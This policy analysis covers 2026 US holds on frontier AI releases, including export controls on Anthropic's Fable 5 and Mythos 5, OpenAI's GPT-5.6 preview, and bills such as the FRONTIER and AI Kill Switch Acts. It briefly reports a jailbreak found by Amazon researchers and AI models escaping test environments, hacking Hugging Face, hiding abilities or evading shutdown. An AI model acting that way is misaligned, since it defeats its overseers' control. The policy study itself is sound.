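Officials' reasons for the export control do not quite match. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, and reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort when Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents this version alongside the company's. An unnamed official told Axios that the model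 had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes these remarks. Under Sacks's explanation, Anthropic could end the delay by fixing the vulnerability, but under the unnamed official's, the delay would last until the government secured its systems, which Anthropic does not control.

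Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

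Anthropic later published more evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, some of them made by competitors. If the result is right, the safeguard failure that Amazon found exposed no unusual danger. The government's best answer is that officials could not know this on June 12, when a small breach might have been the first sign of a larger one. They had a report of a breach from a credible source, and Anthropic itself described the model behind the safeguards as better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts.

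It is unclear from the record whether Anthropic refused an earlier request to pause, and the company did not address the claim in either of its two statements. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick about it in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked when officials first raised their concerns, which evaluations those officials relied on, whether other models had the same capability, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction.

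During the hold, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks harmful requests. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the department's order. By Anthropic's account, CAISI agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

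Commerce eased the restrictions in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on June 26 that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved entities without a license. He also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, and the public lost access for 19. Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to future models and their safeguards, rapid reports of significant jailbreaks, and a share of its computing power for government testing.

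The same post proposed a way to score jailbreaks, since neither the industry nor governments had an agreed standard for when to act. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria. Such a scale could help a legislature decide which failed safeguards justify a delay, though a developer under investigation should not do the scoring alone.

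### How a limit on foreign access became a shutdown

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations let the bureau immediately require a license for a particular kind of transaction by sending a company an "is informed" letter, without the public comment that usually precedes a rule. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein describes the Anthropic case as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

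Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The June letter therefore covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as users abroad. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American citizens. Transformer argues that officials wanted this result and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models entirely. The reported request for a pause makes that plausible, but the letter itself covered only foreign nationals.

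Critics doubt several steps of this reasoning. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the regulations, which concerns military-intelligence uses and users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. His letter covered foreign nationals of every country and did not identify a military-intelligence use. He also cited a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process attached to that power. According to S&P Global (2026), bureau head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

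The main difficulty is whether using a model counts as an export. A user abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, stay on the developer's servers. The Harvard essay cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export jurisdiction to foreign remote access. That suggests many members thought existing law did not cover such access, although legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already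 has.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an analysis by the export lawyer Loveless, presents the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Another argument for the government is that access to a model can transfer part of its ability through distillation, in which someone asks the model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay replies that if the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release.

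Rozenshtein suggests instead that an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be an export, because the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. This theory avoids the problem with access, since the user plainly receives the answer. But it would support controls only on certain answers, and the letter named whole models. To justify the broader ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably keep the dangerous answers from foreign users, which was the fact in dispute.

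The government's authority is clearest over model weights. But a control on the weights would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards, and would not have affected ordinary customers. Commerce had also weakened its position on weights in May 2025, when it rescinded the Biden-era rule that put them on the control list. Sanctions law reaches some cloud services, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials". Legion Legaltech, which sued on June 23, argues that the models and their answers are such materials, and its complaint also invokes free-speech principles. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit began.

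Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. The Harvard essay's description seems more accurate for the order Lutnick sent, because the legal theories that best fit the regulations would support much narrower restrictions than the order imposed.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, after showing officials its plans and the model's capabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access.

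Far less is known about this hold than about Anthropic's. Politico reported that OpenAI consulted the White House science office and the National Cyber Director, according to a summary in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. The public record does not show what finding, if any, prompted the request, or whether a government test produced that finding. It also shows no change to the model's safeguards. The government's role in choosing the partners is unclear too. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about their participation, while the press reported that the White House approved them.

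On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, twelve days after the preview began. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) says the GPT-5.6 delay answers whether the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Fable order had left open. However, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order after its own.

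| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding behind the hold | A jailbreak that exposed software flaws | No separate finding disclosed; same underlying model as Fable 5 | None disclosed |
| Who made it | Amazon researchers | Amazon researchers, for Fable 5 | Unknown |
| Government testing | Before launch; CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | Commerce evaluated "diversion risks" | OpenAI showed officials the model's capabilities; no test result disclosed |
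| What the developer changed | New classifier; more cooperation with government | Access for approved organizations first | Limited preview in place of an open launch |
| Government's instrument | Export license requirement | Export license requirement | Request |
| Length | June 12 to July 1 | June 12 to June 26 for approved organizations; controls lifted June 30 | June 26 to clearance on July 8 |

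### The secret framework and the White House Accord

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished in time and showed it to the participating companies at the White House in early August. They decided not to publish it, but some of its terms leaked. Companies may submit closed models, whose weights they keep private, and the government reviews them under agreed security terms. The framework does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), although nobody can recall them by then.

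Critics with very different views of regulation objected to the secrecy. In an August report by Fortune (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies would not work. Semafor published a milder interpretation, that there was not yet much of a rulebook to hide. Rules for early aircraft also developed slowly, and officials may still be learning what to test for. But inexperience would be a reason to publish a draft and ask for comments. Security concerns could justify withholding the hacking benchmark, but officials could still publish the deadlines and the way to contest a decision.

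The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued. In September it narrowed its request to four categories, including the framework's text and the legal authority behind it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material that other statutes keep secret, and privileged internal communications.

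In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters for Britain, whose institute depends on developers voluntarily giving it access and helped test Fable 5 before its launch. If the framework restricted this, a developer might have to choose between cooperating with Washington and London.

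On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions possible future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legal duties, so a signatory that ignored a bad test result would not be breaking the law by doing so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

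### Is this de facto licensing?

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The government now sets the standards a model must meet, decides who sees it early and influences when the public can use it. Companies that watched Anthropic lose its newest products overnight have good reason to treat a request as an instruction. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying, when the controls ended, that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", wording that supports Conner's view.

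Anthropic released Fable 5 without a license and broke no known rule by doing so, whereas an approval rule would have made it illegal to launch without a regulator's consent. For the next 18 days, a Commerce order required a license for foreign access to two named models only. This is closer to a power to suspend access until a license is granted. The GPT-5.6 launch looked more like an approval rule in practice, since OpenAI waited for approval before its broad launch. However, OpenAI had no known legal obligation to wait, and could in principle have launched and risked an order like the one Anthropic received.

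The label therefore describes the pressure on companies more accurately than it describes the law. A company refused under a licensing statute would normally have a standard to meet, a decision to appeal and perhaps a deadline. OpenAI received only a request, which is difficult to challenge in court because it imposes no formal obligation. Transformer calls the arrangement the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and applied after release. The government's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" also led critics to suspect political motives.

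In practice, a developer in December 2026 may release a frontier model without federal permission but can only guess how the government would react. Anthropic and OpenAI each waited less than three weeks for general release, shorter than the 30 days of access in the June order. Neither wait had a published limit when it began, and the next one could be longer.

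## How would the FRONTIER Act stop a release?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a dangerous test result would normally delay a release only if the Secretary of Commerce used the bill's emergency suspension power. The bill does not require a government test before each release, and developers could launch without waiting for an official answer.

### Origin and status

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on June 4, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reports that they wanted comments from industry, researchers and the public before introducing a bill. The draft combined rules for frontier developers with sections on schools, labor statistics and research computing. It would also have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically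 regulating" the development of AI models.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought its preemption of state law made it "net-negative as written". More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the later bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

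The sponsors cut the draft down to its frontier rules, narrowed the preemption and introduced the result on July 23 with two more members from each party. One of them, Erin Houchin, said in a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Bullock's list of the draft's main catastrophic-risk provisions includes no emergency power to halt a model, but section 8 of the new bill contains one. King quotes Bullock as calling the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

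The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and the House had recorded no further action by early September. Even committee approval might not have led to a vote, since none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Separate Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes President Trump as still opposed to regulation. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

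### How a finding reaches the Secretary

Only the licensed private assessors, the IVOs, would have a duty to report a dangerous model to the Secretary. The bill would require a "very large" developer to hire one. A developer is very large if it and its affiliates had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion and still be exempt from this requirement because it had not yet sold anything.

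The IVO would have access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems. Under section 5 of the U.S. House text, it must report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether it is adequate. If a model gains new abilities between reports and the IVO decides that its earlier approval no longer holds, the IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run this system, could also demand an extra assessment at any time.

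To make an emergency referral, the IVO must reach the more serious conclusion that the model falls short of the bill's benchmark "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". The benchmark requires benefits to outweigh catastrophic risk. After reaching that conclusion, the IVO has at most 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who must consider it but does not have to issue an order.

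The Secretary may also act without a referral, on information from any source. This matters for smaller frontier developers, which have no IVO, and for government testing, because the bill never mentions CAISI. A CAISI evaluator who found the pathogen problem could tell the Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, but the bill sets no deadline for telling the Secretary. An escape like the one Houchin described would probably count as a "loss of control". The developer would have to report it to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, but the report would not suspend the model.

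The bill is weaker when an IVO finds bad safeguards but no imminent danger. The developer must describe the corrective steps it "has taken or intends to take", but section 5 does not plainly require it to carry out the IVO's recommendations. Bullock criticized the June draft for much the same gap. Section 3 requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Those rules might make the recommendations binding, but the phrase could refer only to failings by the IVOs.

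The referral system would also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first suitable license to hire an IVO. If everyone used the full time, the first IVO might not begin work until about 18 months after enactment, or later if licensing took longer. The Secretary's emergency power, by contrast, would take effect the day the bill became law.

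### From provisional order to renewal

The Secretary can issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order requires a written finding that states the facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them. This weakens the department's incentive to publish methods, because without them it never has to prepare the assessment.

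Each order must describe the risk, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. If the developer could remove the danger by making a change, the order must describe that change. The Secretary can restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, so an order could keep the pathogen model from the public but allow selected vaccine laboratories to use it. An order could also permit a release once a specified filter was working. Unless the order provides otherwise, it covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the original model's outputs.

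The table shows the longest timeline, counting from the day the Secretary serves the order.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to apply for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for a decision, if the developer applied on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
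| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |
| 225 | A first renewal of the full 90 days lapses |

A developer can shorten the first stage by applying early for a hearing, because a provisional order also ends seven days after the hearing decision. If the developer applied on day 2 and the decision came on day 20, the provisional order would end on day 27 unless the Secretary issued a final order. If the developer never applied, the Secretary could issue a final order as soon as the ten days to apply had passed, and that order would end around day 101.

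The hearing gives the developer all the information the Secretary relied on. But the Secretary or a hearing officer the Secretary picks would run it, so the department would be judging its own order. The bill doesn't define the "adequate evidence" that the Secretary must show. Federal contracting rules, which require adequate evidence to suspend a contractor, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts used that definition, the department could meet the standard without proving that the danger was more likely than not.

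The Secretary must lift an order when the developer meets the order's conditions or the imminent risk has passed, and must answer any request to lift it within 14 days. If a developer repaired its filter by day 20 and applied at once, it would have an answer by day 34. A developer that could not repair the problem might wait much longer, because the bill does not limit the number of renewals, although each one requires a new finding based on current facts. Three full renewals would extend the halt to 405 days.

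### When a court could intervene

A court could not review the merits of a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Only constitutional claims could proceed earlier, and judges may later decide whether that restriction is constitutional. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge would have to set a schedule within ten days and could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

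If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court would rule on its merits, so the Secretary could delay a launch by up to 45 days on evidence that no judge had examined. That is more than twice as long as either hold in 2026. The bill allows a second provisional order only if the facts are materially different.

The public might not learn about a delay under a provisional order, because the Secretary would not have to publish the order. Only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order must be published, with redactions where necessary. A company that postponed a launch under a provisional order might therefore have to explain the delay to customers before the government did. Congress would receive a copy of the provisional order and, when it ended, an explanation, which is more oversight than Congress had over the GPT-5.6 request.

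### Would the pathogen result be enough?

The bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form. In the earlier pathogen example, the model's help goes beyond what public sources offer, which strengthens the Secretary's case. The Secretary would still need to show a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and a test of laboratory skill doesn't establish that by itself.

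The word "imminent" is harder to interpret. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the risk has to be close even if the disaster is not, so a dangerous model three weeks from launch would qualify. A judge might object that this makes "imminent" nearly meaningless and ask for evidence that an attack was near, which almost no pre-release test could provide. The literal reading seems stronger to the extent that courts follow a statute's own definitions, but a cautious Secretary might not want to rely on it to order a halt.

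If the evaluators tested a version without safeguards, the department would also need evidence about the finished product, perhaps a demonstration that testers could get past its filters. A result from the unprotected version could more easily justify restricting internal use or the release of the model's weights, because the filters offer less protection in those cases.

An IVO would have no duty to refer the model to the Secretary if it found the result alarming but decided that the danger was not imminent, or that the model's value to medicine outweighed it. If the IVO withdrew its earlier approval and took the full seven days to report, the developer's final response would reach the Under Secretary 21 days after that, on day 28, a week after the launch.

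The other way to stop this launch is an injunction under Section 4, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The US attorney general could seek one, as could state attorneys general who have opted into the reporting system. If the company's framework ruled out releasing a model that helps novices with pathogens, a court could block the release without finding that a catastrophe was imminent. California's SB 53 provides no such injunction. The company could weaken its framework, as it can in California, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for its contents.

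If the Secretary suspended the model on the day of the finding, the first two orders could hold it until day 135. The launch would be delayed by about 16 weeks before the Secretary had to renew an order.

### The penalties for ignoring an order

A company that violates an emergency order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum daily fine would be 7.3 percent of its daily revenue. If it violated a 90-day order every day, it would owe up to $900 million and take in about $12.3 billion. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one day would exceed a week's revenue.

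The fine alone might not stop the largest companies, particularly if they thought a few weeks' lead over a competitor was worth more than the fine. But the attorney general could also obtain an injunction without proving irreparable harm, which the government normally has to prove, and a company that defied it would be in contempt of court. The company couldn't use the enforcement case to reopen the question of whether a final order was valid.

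The bill also makes willful violations a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to ten years in prison. This applies to anyone who willfully directs or induces a violation, so a chief executive who ordered a forbidden launch could go to prison. Executives have much more reason to fear prison than the civil fine. None of these penalties applies to a company that releases a dangerous model before the Secretary has issued an order.

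### The only federal route

Section 8 would bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to limit a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. For such risks, the bill would replace the improvised methods of 2026. Bullock argued after the Fable order that Congress should act because officials had relied on laws not designed for frontier AI and had given the company no due process.

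However, whether the clause applies depends on the government's reason for acting. If the Commerce Department repeated its June order and said it feared a catastrophic cyberattack, the developer would have a good case. If officials instead cited access by a foreign military, or a risk below the bill's threshold of casualties and damage, they could argue that export controls remained available. Officials would then be freer to improvise against a lesser danger than against a catastrophic one. The clause applies when catastrophic risk is even a "substantial part" of the reason, so a court could examine whether the stated reason was genuine, but that would take time.

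Informal requests are harder still. The clause covers "any action" whose purpose or effect is to limit a model, which might include a request like the one OpenAI received. But making a request unenforceable changes little if the company never had a legal duty to obey it, and one that wanted good relations with the government would be unlikely to sue.

The main objection to a single route is that one official could block a halt by doing nothing. If the Secretary doubted a danger that the intelligence agencies took seriously, the agencies could not impose their own halt on catastrophic-risk grounds. Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. The president could press the Secretary to act or appoint a new one, but a quick response would still depend heavily on one person's judgment.

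### What would happen to state laws

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set terms for their own purchases. This preemption is narrower than the June draft's, but it would be permanent, while the draft's would have expired after three years.

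It isn't clear whether the word "new" protects existing state laws. King describes the clause as taking precedence over new state laws, but the Office of Rep. Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the sponsors were targeting. A court would start from the text, so California could argue that obligations in force since January 2026 are not new. If that argument failed, preemption would apply from enactment, while large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety framework and arrange their first audit.

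The clause would probably block a state approval rule, because it defines outside auditing to include any requirement to obtain "certification" or "other approval" as a condition of release. A state might still be able to prohibit developers from releasing dangerous models, as New York's legislature voted to do in 2025. That duty fits less easily into the three areas, because developers judge their own models and need not report anything or hire anyone. Developers would argue that it conflicts with a federal system that leaves emergency halts to the Secretary, and the FRONTIER Act does not settle that dispute.

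### Can the new office do the work?

A single line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary's position and lets the Secretary appoint the officeholder. The bill authorizes no money or special hiring powers, and its registration fees may cover only the cost of registration. Within 180 days, the office would have to set minimum standards for safety frameworks, create a licensing system for IVOs, and write criteria for when a changed model or framework needs new scrutiny. It would also review every incident report that developers submit. The June draft gave CAISI comparable work and authorized $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029.

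King answers that the bill moves most of the technical work to private specialists, who would compete for clients and could lose their licenses for biased or careless assessments. He wants Congress to fund CAISI separately so it can develop testing methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. Congress could also pay for the new office through an ordinary spending bill, which the draft's $100 million would have required too.

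In his defense of the June draft, Bullock also replies that regulators take a long time to build expertise, so Congress should create the legal structure before an emergency makes it necessary, even if the department uses it poorly at first.

These are good reasons to pass a bill with a weak office rather than no bill, but they don't remove the problem with emergency orders. Private assessors can identify a danger, but the Secretary still has to defend the order at a hearing and make a new finding for every renewal. Competition may not make the assessors strict either, because developers choose and pay them and might prefer one that rarely objects. The bill counters this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a license, but both require an Under Secretary with enough staff to check the assessors' work. The bill also makes IVOs immune from most lawsuits over catastrophic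 harm, so injured people could seldom challenge that work in court.

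## How do the other US proposals differ on who can block a release?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order an emergency halt. Rival proposals would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, a federal judge or no one. Most of them would require testing, so they differ mainly over what happens after a bad result. Two of the rivals, the AI Kill Switch Act and a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, are bills in Congress, and the others are proposals from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

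### Compulsory tests and late results

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require a CAISI evaluation before release but give CAISI no veto. According to Khan, companies would also have to test for severe risks themselves, add safeguards and explain why the remaining risks are "appropriately managed". In the pathogen case, the developer could write that explanation and launch on schedule, even if CAISI thought the explanation was poor. The main deterrent would be the threat of lawsuits. Khan thinks the consequences for breaching the other duties would come from liability for severe harm, but the blueprint covers liability in a single principle and never defines "severe risk".

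Hawley (R-Missouri) and Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would assign the testing to the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Releasing a model without taking part would be illegal, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. However, the bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, so a developer that had answered every request could release a model that tested badly.

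Anthropic's June framework would have developers run their own tests and regularly use at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk reports, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish its own view of the danger. Anthropic acknowledges that developers might shop for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random when the stakes are high.

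If a test runs late, OpenAI's plan lets the developer release the model once CAISI's deadline passes. Anthropic's framework counts it as a violation if the evaluator lacked the time or access to do the work properly, so a company would gain nothing by handing over a model just before launch. OpenAI's rule suits delays that are not the developer's fault, such as a staff shortage at CAISI, while Anthropic's suits delays the developer causes, such as by giving a private evaluator only a week. A statute could handle both cases by setting a deadline and pausing it whenever the developer is slow to provide access.

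Anthropic's chief executive has since asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Government agencies, private organizations they license, or both would carry out the mandatory tests, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

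In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) also called for mandatory government testing before release, but only at the "true frontier". Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that Microsoft would exempt open-weight models to spare smaller developers rules they cannot meet.

### Who could order a halt

The AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest about who decides. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or slow a model, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Commerce. Companies would have to build the technical means to obey. Fines could reach $20 million a day, twice the maximum in the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran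 (R-Texas) announced the bill on July 23, the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The bill's listed triggers include conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. Those thresholds are far lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but they apply to harm that has already happened. Other triggers are a loss of control and a model's attempts to conceal its abilities or evade a shutdown order. A model that hid its abilities during a pre-release test might therefore qualify. The pathogen model, which openly gave a novice dangerous help in a test, fits none of these examples. The bill is better suited to stopping a model that has gone wrong than to delaying a release.

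Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that lets the government halt any frontier model it considers too dangerous, including by blocking its launch. Smith (2026) made the request on December 8 in *AI safety can't wait*, writing that AI systems had defied instructions during the year and that AI-enabled cyberattacks had taken down services. Under the white paper's graduated measures, officials would first demand more information, tests, safeguards or conditions on deployment, and could then restrict a developer's computing power. This power could be broad, because a condition on deployment halts the release until the developer meets it. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges*, notes that Microsoft has not named the agency that would hold the power.

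Anthropic's position changed over the year. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted Amodei as writing that releases of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". The framework published with his essay was more tentative. It offered lawmakers several ways to "block or deter" unsafe models, but most of these measures would take effect after launch. An agency would review each model's system card (the safety document published at release), along with the risk reports and the evaluators' reviews. If it found a violation, it could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

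One of the framework's optional safeguards would greatly reduce the value of a government test. It would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk and let it act only on four listed violations, one of which is a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or the independent evaluator. If CAISI found the pathogen problem and the company's evaluator missed it, the agency might have no grounds to act, unless CAISI was itself the evaluator.

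In November Amodei proposed a wider power, which would let the government block internal training and use as well as releases when they present "an unacceptable risk to the public". The government would have to follow a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which suggests that an agency would issue the order. The risk threshold is lower than in the draft bill his company had circulated a few weeks earlier.

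### Anthropic's leaked draft

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft under which the Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court and proving its case there. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators paid by the developers would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices before Politico published it on October 16.

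Safety advocates thought this made a halt far too difficult. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge could hardly decide whether a danger was imminent without considering that harm, so the omission may matter less than Calvin suggests. But it would give a developer an argument for keeping a model on sale even after the government had proved the danger.

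The critics also criticized the evaluators' lack of independence. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make it harder than under existing law to get a court order blocking a model. Hashim did find some parts of the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security and models that escape containment.

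Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Anthropic would rewrite the preemption language to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

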